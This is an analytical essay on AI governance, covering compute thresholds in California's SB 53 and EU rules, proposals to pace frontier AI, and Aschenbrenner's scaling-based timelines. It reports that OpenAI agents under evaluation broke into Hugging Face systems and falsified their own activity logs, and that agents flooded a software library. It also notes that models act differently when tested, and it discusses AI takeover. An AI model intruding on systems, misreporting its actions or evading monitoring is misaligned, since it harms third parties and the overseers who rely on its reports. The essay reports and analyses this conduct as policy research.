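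Hooker proposed a moving threshold, for example one that covers the top few per cent of each year's models, together with an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. A percentile threshold keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but a developer cannot know before training whether the law will apply, because that depends on what its competitors do that year. A percentile threshold would also exempt most new models even if all of them were dangerous.

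Newsom raised a version of the objection when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked in the Trump White House in 2025, thinks the law should regulate the companies that build frontier AI instead of individual models. He and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that much of the risk comes from company-wide practices, such as how well a company guards its systems and how it uses unreleased models. They would cover a company once its yearly spending on AI research and development passes a threshold such as $1 billion. Critics usually reply that spending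 is also a proxy, and that a company can spend heavily on AI that threatens nobody. But the proposal removes the incentive to keep a model just under a compute threshold. Events in 2026 also made the proposal look stronger.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI made the incident public, although California's new law on reporting AI incidents did not require a report. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official in the governor's emergency services office, told a legislative hearing that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

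Some people have taken "threshold" here to mean the 10²⁶ training-compute line. It could also mean the model's status as an unreleased system or the law's definition of a reportable incident. The public evidence suggests it means the definition of a reportable incident.

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and the institute's recommendations to California set out how narrow they are:

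- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

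Nobody was hurt, and nobody has estimated the damage at anywhere near a billion dollars, so the intrusion falls outside the physical-harm and catastrophe categories. The deception category comes closer to applying, because researchers at METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. The exception for evaluations may not have applied, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills and the test was not obviously designed to elicit false logs. Even so, OpenAI would have had to report the behaviour only if it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI had to make that judgement itself, and LawAI says no developer can make it with confidence.

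The model's internal status alone does not explain the gap, because the drafters of SB 53 plainly had unreleased models in mind. The law's text, which the law firm Sidley reproduces, requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in the internal use of their models, and an incident report must specify whether it concerns internal use. OpenAI has nonetheless asked California to change the law so that it clearly reaches models in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants the law to cover "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. These changes would affect both the definition of an incident and the stage at which the law applies.

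LawAI notes that public information does not settle whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the breach used more or less than 10²⁶ operations. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, in a December statement, attributed the law's failure to cover the incident to its reliance on the compute threshold. In the same statement, he acknowledged that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training figures. He may be right that the model was under the threshold, but he has given no evidence for it.

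The definition's physical-harm requirement excludes the intrusion whichever side of the compute threshold the model was on. The result would have been the same if OpenAI had trained the model with 10²⁷ operations, or if California had set the threshold at 10²⁵ or had set none. The case is therefore poor evidence about compute thresholds, although people on several sides of the debate now cite it as if it were a direct test of them.

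Before SB 53 passed, legislators weakened its requirement to report hacking so that it applied only when physical harm occurred, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. New York's bill at the time required a report even for a potential for serious harm. A spokesperson for California's emergency services office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to require a report each time an AI company is caught up in a cyberattack.

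Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, believes that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. SB 1047 defined a safety incident more broadly than SB 53, as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and listed a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested as an example. It used the same compute threshold as SB 53 but added a cost condition. If Wiener is right, the difference comes entirely from the definition. If the model was below the 10²⁶ threshold, SB 1047 would not have covered the intrusion either.

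OpenAI reported the intrusion to the EU's AI Office, but LawAI does not think the EU's lower compute threshold was the reason. The AI Act defines a serious incident by harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, and lawyers usually read "property" as physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines do not bind the courts. The Act also covers mainly models on the EU market. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on 9 July, during the incident, so the Act applied more clearly to it than to the unreleased model. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May, when its agents flooded a public library of Ruby software with hundreds of packages.

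California has also responded outside SB 53. On 16 November it sued OpenAI over 80 incidents in which the company lost control of its agents, including the Hugging Face breach, according to *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026).

### What California plans to change

After the intrusion, Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws, including the definition of a critical safety incident. LawAI proposed requiring developers to report certain events even if they cause no harm, such as an autonomous cyberattack by a model or a model getting around its developer's controls. It also proposed that frontier developers report incidents involving any of their foundation models, including those below the 10²⁶ threshold. LawAI expects models below that threshold to overtake today's frontier soon, in which case the current rule would cover very few incidents.

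California published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists state-written safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, broader incident reporting, a power to order an emergency shutdown, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors. The summary contains no compute figure. Nearly everything on the list concerns what developers must do, so a separate decision is needed on which developers the measures cover.

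On 7 December, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which takes up the report's recommendations and in places goes beyond them. The bill would lower SB 53's training-compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations and place outside evaluators inside frontier companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports the bill and expects it to pass in roughly its present form. The argument for lowering the threshold had by then become much stronger because of what Anthropic had published three days earlier.

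### Most of Anthropic's models are under the line

On 4 December 2026, McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and one of two lead authors on the 2020 Kaplan paper, wrote that people generally overestimate how much compute the company uses. He said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took considerably less. The models below 10²⁶ included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. He attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. He concluded that compute is a less accurate guide to the frontier than outsiders expect, and that a rule based only on a 10²⁶ threshold could miss highly capable models.

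*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports a clarification from McCandlish that the figure covers all of training, including reinforcement learning and the other steps after the initial run. SB 53 counts compute the same way. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and in a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov, who writes often about training runs, guesses that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, did exceed 10²⁶. If so, California's threshold catches these two models but misses many of those just below them.

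Anthropic had expected its models to be well past the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold by now. In early 2025 it told the business-school professor Ethan Mollick, in a note that the programmer Willison quotes, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Some presumably are, but the company also found that it could improve its models while staying under the threshold.

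A compute threshold can work as a filter without ranking models accurately, but frontier models need to be above it, and some are below 10²⁶ operations. This is the most serious evidence yet against using 10²⁶ as a filter. Under SB 53, the duty to report an incident applies only to frontier models, which the law defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a Claude model below the threshold escaped Anthropic's control and someone died as a result, SB 53 would not require the company to report it.

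The disclosure comes only from Anthropic, which says it trains more efficiently than its rivals and benefits from that reputation. But McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the figure hurt Anthropic competitively. Anthropic is also asking for a lower threshold, which he expects to affect it more than most other developers. A company trying to avoid oversight would have kept the figure private. Other laboratories have made no comparable statement, so it remains possible that 10²⁶ works reasonably well for OpenAI, Google and xAI. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 is well above that threshold.

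### The quarrel over 10²⁵

When Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, it called the threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. Gundlach's estimate of algorithmic progress is 2.1 times a year, or about ninefold over three years. A tenfold cut three years after Biden's order closely matches that, but it is already too small according to higher estimates.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, has led the opposition. In October he attacked the federal draft in a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces in part. He wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed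 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put leading frontier models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and argued that large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

Sacks's figure is plausible for the largest models. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online discussion of the state of the field, makes a rough estimate based on 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which together perform about 4 × 10²⁰ low-precision operations per second. Three months at 40% of that speed comes to about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, and the discussion gives around 10²⁷ for Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Spud. Sacks and McCandlish can both be right, since Sacks is describing the largest models and McCandlish is describing most of one company's models. But a threshold near 10²⁷, in line with Sacks's view of the frontier, would exempt nearly everything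 Anthropic sold in 2026.

Sacks is right that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, used alone, will reach companies far from the frontier. On the same assumptions about an H100, a run of that size takes about 3.5 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, it would cost $7 million before salaries and failed experiments, compared with about $70 million for a run of 10²⁶. Many start-ups can raise $7 million, and more of them will be able to afford such a run as chips get cheaper.

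A low compute threshold can be combined with other conditions, though. According to IT之家, Anthropic proposed a lower threshold for models from large AI developers. If "large" includes a revenue condition like SB 53's $500 million, most start-ups stay exempt from the heavier duties however much compute they use, and Sacks's remaining objection is about drafting. The effect of a low threshold also depends on the duties attached to it. Publishing a short report costs a small company little, but hosting an evaluator costs a lot. Without a revenue condition, a low threshold that would be harmless under SB 53's lighter duties could therefore be a heavy burden under AB 1's.

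### What else could a law count?

Regulators could instead base thresholds on a developer's revenue or research spending. Both already appear in company accounts, and neither falls when somebody finds a better training method. A rule that applies to the developer also covers its small and unreleased models. But a revenue threshold would have missed Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which raised billions of dollars before it sold anything. A research-spending threshold would catch a company like that, but it would lead to arguments about what counts as AI research in a firm that does many other things.

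Tests of dangerous abilities measure something much closer to what lawmakers care about, but they come late and are expensive. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly behave differently when they detect a test. A law that relies on these tests must specify who has to run them, and it cannot require every student who trains a model to hire biosecurity experts. Lawmakers therefore still need an inexpensive way to decide which models to test, and they must again choose between compute and money as the criterion.

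In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories use pretraining loss, the quantity that scaling laws predict, when setting common limits for themselves. Kaplan (2026) replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Unlike a count of operations, pretraining loss reflects better algorithms, but it does not reflect reinforcement learning. A legal threshold based on loss would also require agreement on which text to measure it on, and Lourie's team found that changing the text can reverse a comparison between models.

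Most serious proposals now combine several tests, and their coverage depends heavily on whether all of them must be met or only one. SB 1047 required both 10²⁶ operations and a cost of $100 million. SB 53's heavier duties require both a 10²⁶ model and $500 million in revenue. Requiring every test to be met protects small companies, but it also exempts any model that fails one. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, for example, are below SB 53's compute threshold, although the company's revenue is far above the revenue threshold. In the EU, meeting one test is enough, because the Commission can designate a model that has not reached 10²⁵ operations.

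A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, has the longest list of criteria. It includes a valuation above $10 billion, $1 billion in capital raised, $500 million a year in AI research spending or in revenue, more than 500 employees working on AI, and training above 10²⁶ operations. It also has a requirement about what the company's systems can do. A list like this is harder to avoid than a single threshold, but regulators have to check more criteria and companies can dispute more of them.

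The evidence from 2026 favours selecting developers by a financial threshold and covering all their foundation models, with a compute threshold to include developers that have little revenue but a very large training run. This rule would have covered every Claude model that McCandlish described, and OpenAI's unreleased model whatever its training compute. It would not have led to a report about Hugging Face without a better definition of an incident. It would also miss a small group that builds a dangerous specialised model on a modest budget. A threshold low enough to include that group would also include thousands of harmless developers, so governments would have to find the group by means other than measuring compute or money.

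## Would limiting compute slow AI down?

A compute threshold lets developers train larger models as long as they accept the duties that apply. Some proposals from 2025 and 2026 would limit the compute itself so that more capable models arrive later, which supporters call pacing. One design caps the size of a training run, and another caps the share of its compute that a company may spend on improving its models. Scaling laws are relevant to the first design because they relate a run's size to the model's loss. They don't describe how quickly researchers find better methods when they have fewer chips.

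### A cap on training runs

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and believe that nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely.

The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Some models already in use took more compute than that to train, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but people could keep using existing models.

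To enforce the limits, governments would first use supply-chain records, mandatory reports and power consumption to locate existing AI chips, and then track new ones from the factory. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

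The scaling laws support this design if the training method stays fixed. By Hoffmann's published formula, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP cannot get its loss below about 1.91 nats, however its developer divides the compute between model size and training data. The formula doesn't show whether a model with that loss is safe. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because, as they acknowledge, nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities.

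But a fixed cap, like a fixed threshold, becomes less restrictive as methods improve. Methods would have to become a hundred times more efficient for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP to match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today. That would take about ten years at the rate Patel and Han measured, under five at the rate in Ho's 2024 study, and two at Ho's more recent guess. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, with interviews and whistleblowers to help expose violations. Over decades, the treaty would have to rely mainly on this research ban.

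### A cap on research compute

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, propose slowing AI research by limiting the chips it uses.

Under Larsen and Dean's plan, an AI company logs every job that runs on its chips and converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. It then sorts the jobs by whether they advance capabilities. The jobs that count as advancing capabilities include experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, running AI agents that help with such experiments or training, and safety work that also makes models more capable. Larsen and Dean admit that this category is hard to define precisely. The company regularly publishes the share of compute that goes to each use, and an independent auditor checks the figures.

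The company then moves compute away from capabilities research, whose share falls from 64% to 19% in the illustration. The share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for research that doesn't advance capabilities rises from 4% to 11%.

This design slows the build-up of better methods between training runs because it caps experiments as well. If a regulator only delays the runs, researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the next run uses all of them at once. Lifland (2026) calls this build-up a "software overhang" in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*.

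### Where the one-year estimate comes from

Larsen and Dean "roughly estimate" that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean the period when AI systems doing AI research rapidly speed up their own improvement. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to arrange a more durable measure, such as MIRI's treaty.

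*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the group's forecasting tool, the AI Futures Model, which predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will reach superintelligence. Estimating the delay from a research cap requires two main assumptions. The first is that smaller training runs produce less capable models, which scaling laws help support. The second is that fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers slow progress in methods. There is no scaling law for this, only formulas that forecasters think reasonable.

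Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one such formula, which comes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Cutting capabilities research from 64% of a company's compute to 15% reduces the compute for that research by a factor of about 4.3. If labour stays the same, progress in methods slows by a factor of 4.3^0.45, or about 1.9. But labour here includes the work of AI agents, which run on the same chips. If agents did all the research work and the company cut that work by the same factor, progress would slow by the full factor of 4.3, because the exponents on compute and labour add up to one.

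The further away an event is, the more a given slowdown delays it. If the slowdown is by a factor of 1.9, a one-year delay implies that the intelligence explosion would otherwise have been about 13 months away. If the factor is 4.3, it would have been less than four months away. These calculations leave out the effect of smaller training runs, and Larsen and Dean's own calculation may differ. A year is a reasonable figure for people who expect AI to take over AI research during 2027, as members of the group do, but someone who expects that to happen later, or not at all, has no reason to accept it.

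The exponent is the weakest part. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, suggests that 3.5 times the compute might make research 1.9 times faster, which implies an exponent of about 0.5. The two figures are close, but both are assumptions, so their agreement proves little. Two other analyses show how much depends on the choice:

- *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that progress in algorithms depends on the compute available for experiments. If compute then grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The paper calls the assumption contestable.
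- Forethought argues that the first systems able to automate AI development fully might produce dramatically better ones within months, even with a fixed amount of computing power. A cap would then have to slow a process that can accelerate without any new chips.

Anthropic's experience offers some evidence that compute caps would slow AI down. The company's *When AI builds itself* describes most AI research as incremental, and large-scale progress as "mostly a function of tools and resources" that determine how many experiments researchers can run and how fast. Tadepalli disputes METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. He puts AI's share below half after counting the growth in research compute that should accompany more productive researchers. He infers that growth from the company's incentives, but if he is right, limiting research compute would remove a large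 part of the acceleration.

A percentage cap also allows more research compute as companies buy chips. A company that tripled its total compute every year would be back to its original amount of research compute after about 16 months, although it would still have far less than without the cap. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, offers a stricter version that limits research to 10% of what a company spent on compute at the end of 2026.

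### From the open letter to the speed limit

Pacing became a mainstream idea inside the AI companies in late July 2026, when more than 1,000 of their employees signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Asking for the ability to slow down is a weaker demand than asking for a slowdown, and it doesn't commit anyone to limiting compute.

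Lifland and colleagues responded a week later with several options. One would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Another would bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive also called for pacing frontier AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The other was the Hugging Face intrusion. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time.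 With current models, he believed, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned this into five principles for legislation. Three cover risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators embedded in the companies. Another would pace the frontier, and one would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, and Amodei says it could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

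*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how far these waits would push back two milestones. The figures are medians of wide distributions, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
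|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, that postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the wait. He thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

The 14-day wait has drawn some scorn. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that reaching a critical level of capability takes six more generations of Claude. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to less than three months.

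### Why not limit FLOP?

Amodei's diagnosis explains much of his choice. If AI-driven research is what has made progress faster, a cap on training runs doesn't address most of the cause. Thousands of copies of a finished model can write code and test ideas without adding to the compute counted as its training. McCandlish's disclosure about Anthropic's models a few days later also suggests that limits based on training operations are a poor way to control the pace of progress.

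This is a good argument against relying on a cap on training runs, but not against a cap on research compute, which covers the copies too. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in September Amodei floated both limits on research compute and a rule that blocks models above a given level of ability unless their safeguards have improved to match. He now prefers the rule because it rewards companies for making models safer, while a compute limit only slows them down.

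Westover replies that nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a highly capable model is safe. Because billions of dollars are at stake, he expects auditors to approve models on weak arguments, letting companies continue much as before. The waiting period has a milder form of the same problem, because somebody must decide when a model is significantly more capable than the last. A compute cap avoids both judgements, though auditors must still decide which research advances capabilities.

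A compute cap also slows research immediately, whereas a waiting period matters more once new models do most of the research. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would combine the two if politics allowed. California's SB 27, a bill introduced in December, combines them but leaves both numbers blank. The state's report had already proposed a power to cap self-improvement. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, would use limits on inputs, safety tests and speed limits in sequence. He warns that if nobody prepares workable versions of these measures, politicians will eventually impose blunter ones, such as shutting down a laboratory.

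### Better methods, foreign rivals and incumbents

Critics of compute limits point out that algorithms would keep improving. This is a serious objection to capping training runs alone, and both MIRI and the AI Futures Project accept it. MIRI would ban algorithmic research, and the AI Futures Project would deprive it of chips. Even if some new ideas still emerged, slowing progress would gain time. Whether developers later make up the lost progress quickly depends on how the limit ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that they would catch up rapidly only if the limit ended suddenly or they found a way around it, and if they could then largely get back to where they would have been.

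Foreign rivals are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pact between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Lifland and colleagues reply that domestic limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies train on the output of American models and could steal American methods. Parrack adds that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute, so it could use less of it for research without falling behind.

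According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. A two-month delay would fit within that lead, but a one-year delay would use up all of it unless China slowed as well. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, more than any American lead can provide, so he wants an international agreement.

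Some people understandably suspect that slowing AI development suits the companies already ahead. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post, notes that it would be convenient for Anthropic if competitors stopped development while it kept earning billions in revenue. Scientific American reports that sceptics see the company's warnings as business strategy.

One reply is to exempt small companies. Amodei's rules would apply only at or near the frontier, and *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says the Californian cap would bind only developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. These exemptions protect start-ups, but not a challenger that has grown large enough to threaten the leaders. If every company may use at most 15% of its compute for research, the company with the most chips can still do the most research. A research company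 with few customers would have to leave most of its chips idle or rent them out. Setting the same absolute limit for every company would restrict the biggest ones most, but they would probably also oppose it more strongly.

A percentage cap would also send most of the freed compute to paying customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, instead finds the main benefit in taking compute from customers. In his economic model, giving that compute to safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% on milder assumptions. Taking some from capabilities research as well lowers the probability by no more than one further percentage point. But Gan's regulator sets a deadline for every new capability, so the model allows little of the delay that Larsen and Dean want.

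## Do scaling laws support short timelines?

A one-year delay matters most to people who expect AI to take over AI research very soon. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for expecting this in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In its opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he argues that AI could quite plausibly take over the job of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027, which is his test for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He writes that this requires only "believing in straight lines on a graph". Some of those lines are scaling laws, but most plot something else.

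### The sum

Aschenbrenner counts progress in factors of ten of effective compute. He compares GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler because it could barely count to five, and GPT-4 (2023) to a bright high-school student because it beat most high-school students on their exams. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Aschenbrenner thinks better methods multiplied effective compute by another 10 to 100.

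He then extends both trends to the end of 2027. Training compute had been growing by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, and he estimates that methods were improving at about the same rate.

| Source of growth, in factors of ten | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Better methods | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |

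The two yearly rates give (0.5 + 0.5) × 4 = 4 factors of ten, or a 10,000-fold increase. His best guess is five factors of ten, which is ten times larger. Reaching it would take something beyond the trend, such as a training cluster costing over $100 billion, which he considers plausible and which would supply the third factor of ten of compute. He argues that the next jump will be as big as the last one, which would take five factors of ten rather than four.

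Aschenbrenner left a further source of progress, which he called "unhobbling", out of the total because it is hard to quantify. Unhobbling means fixing whatever stops a model from using abilities it already has, for example by letting it reason step by step or use a computer. On a set of tasks from METR, the raw GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time, the released version 20%, and a version with better tools and later training nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner expected such gains to turn chatbots into agents that work like a remote colleague. He also guessed that letting a model think for millions of tokens instead of hundreds might improve it as much as 1,000 times more training compute would. He extrapolated that figure from a study of the board game Hex.

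The next chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, argues for the last step. Once models can do AI research, a company could run perhaps 100 million of them. They would make a decade's worth of improvements in methods in a year or less, which would add another five factors of ten.

### Which steps does a scaling law support?

Scaling laws support one step in this argument, that loss keeps falling if effective compute keeps growing. But each successive increase in compute by the same factor reduces loss by less. Suppose GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, near the middle of the range Aschenbrenner uses. By Hoffmann's published formula, the 100,000-fold increase leading up to that level reduces loss by about 0.7 nats, while the next 100,000-fold increase reduces it by only about 0.12 nats. That smaller reduction might bring enormous gains in ability, but the formula gives no reason to expect another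 leap like the one from preschooler to high-school student.

Scaling laws also do not predict that developers will find the money and chips. Aschenbrenner argues for that separately, from planned investments and rumoured chip orders, and he expects the growth to end. He thinks the economy can bear clusters costing about $100 billion to $1 trillion at most. He also argues that specialising chips for AI brings large gains only once, and that researchers will use up the easiest improvements in methods. He expects about ten orders of magnitude of growth this decade, followed by a "slow slog".

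Aschenbrenner argues from this that much of the probability of AGI arriving falls in this decade. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, so he spreads his uncertainty over orders of magnitude of compute instead of over years, and developers are passing through those orders of magnitude unusually fast. The reasoning is sound, but it yields a high chance of AGI by 2030 only for someone who already thinks the requirement probably lies within the next ten orders of magnitude. Loss curves don't show what loss a model must reach to do an AI researcher's work. Aschenbrenner accepts that AGI could be a long way off if the present growth doesn't produce it in five to ten years.

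To argue that lower loss will lead to human-level work, he cites OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding scores and Schaeffer's paper on emergence. Both concern abilities that smaller models already show in part, so the rest of the argument depends on his comparison of models to a growing child. He admits that comparing models with people is "difficult and flawed", and the scale from preschooler to PhD has no unit, so nobody can check whether equal steps in compute move a model equally far along it.

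The step about automated research depends on how much extra researchers help when the number of chips stays the same. Aschenbrenner calls the limit on chips the most important bottleneck, but argues that a million times more research effort need only make research ten times faster. He thinks automated researchers could manage this by avoiding bugs, choosing experiments well and testing ideas in small models. Laboratories do use scaling laws to predict the results of large training runs from small ones, which helps with such tests. But some improvements show their full value only at scale, as Gundlach's comparison of LSTMs and transformers suggests. Aschenbrenner also counts the move from Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's, which he describes as fixing a bug, among breakthroughs so simple that AI could make them, but Hoffmann's team needed more than 400 training runs to find that fix.

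He credits James Bradbury with perhaps the most compelling counterargument: if extra research effort speeds up progress so much, tens of thousands of academic researchers should be contributing far more at the frontier than they do. One obvious explanation is that they lack compute, which would hold back automated researchers too.

### Data, power, chips and money

Aschenbrenner saw "a very real chance" that a shortage of training text would stall progress, though he expected laboratories to overcome it with synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, contains about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed. Repeating text helps for a while, but he cites research in which the benefit nearly disappeared after 16 passes.

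In *AI Timelines and National Security*, published by Lawfare in August, Kannegieter (2024) objected that this was faith rather than a solution. Analysts thought high-quality public text might run out by about 2028, and copyright suits threatened some of the data developers already used. Much expert knowledge had never been written down. Nobody had shown how to generate artificial data that represented the real world well.

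*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a more optimistic analysis that Epoch AI published the same month, covers power, chip production, data and the delays inside very large clusters. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030 if developers chose to pay for it, with power and chips as the tightest limits. The largest run Epoch AI knows of, Grok 4 in 2025, used about a 400th of that amount. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year, they would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2029.

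None of these limits has stopped progress so far, but they have changed how developers pursue it. After pre-training disappointed in late 2024, much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, one of the workarounds Aschenbrenner had suggested, which needs far less new human text. Kannegieter was right that in mid-2024 nobody outside the laboratories could show it would work.

Power has become a serious constraint, as Aschenbrenner predicted. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his forecasts, reports that buyers wait up to six years for large gas turbines and that manufacturers' order books are full through 2027. Companies have responded by building their own supply. Meta, for example, ordered ten gas plants for a planned data centre in Louisiana.

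Revenue has grown more slowly than Leopold Aschenbrenner expected. He predicted that a leading company would reach annualized revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) puts the best figure as of March at about $60 billion. A commenter on the piece reasonably replied that missing by less than a factor of two is not bad, especially with three months left. But revenue matters to Aschenbrenner's argument because investors will pay for the later tenfold increases in compute only if they expect a return.

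### Was GPT-4 really like a high-school student?

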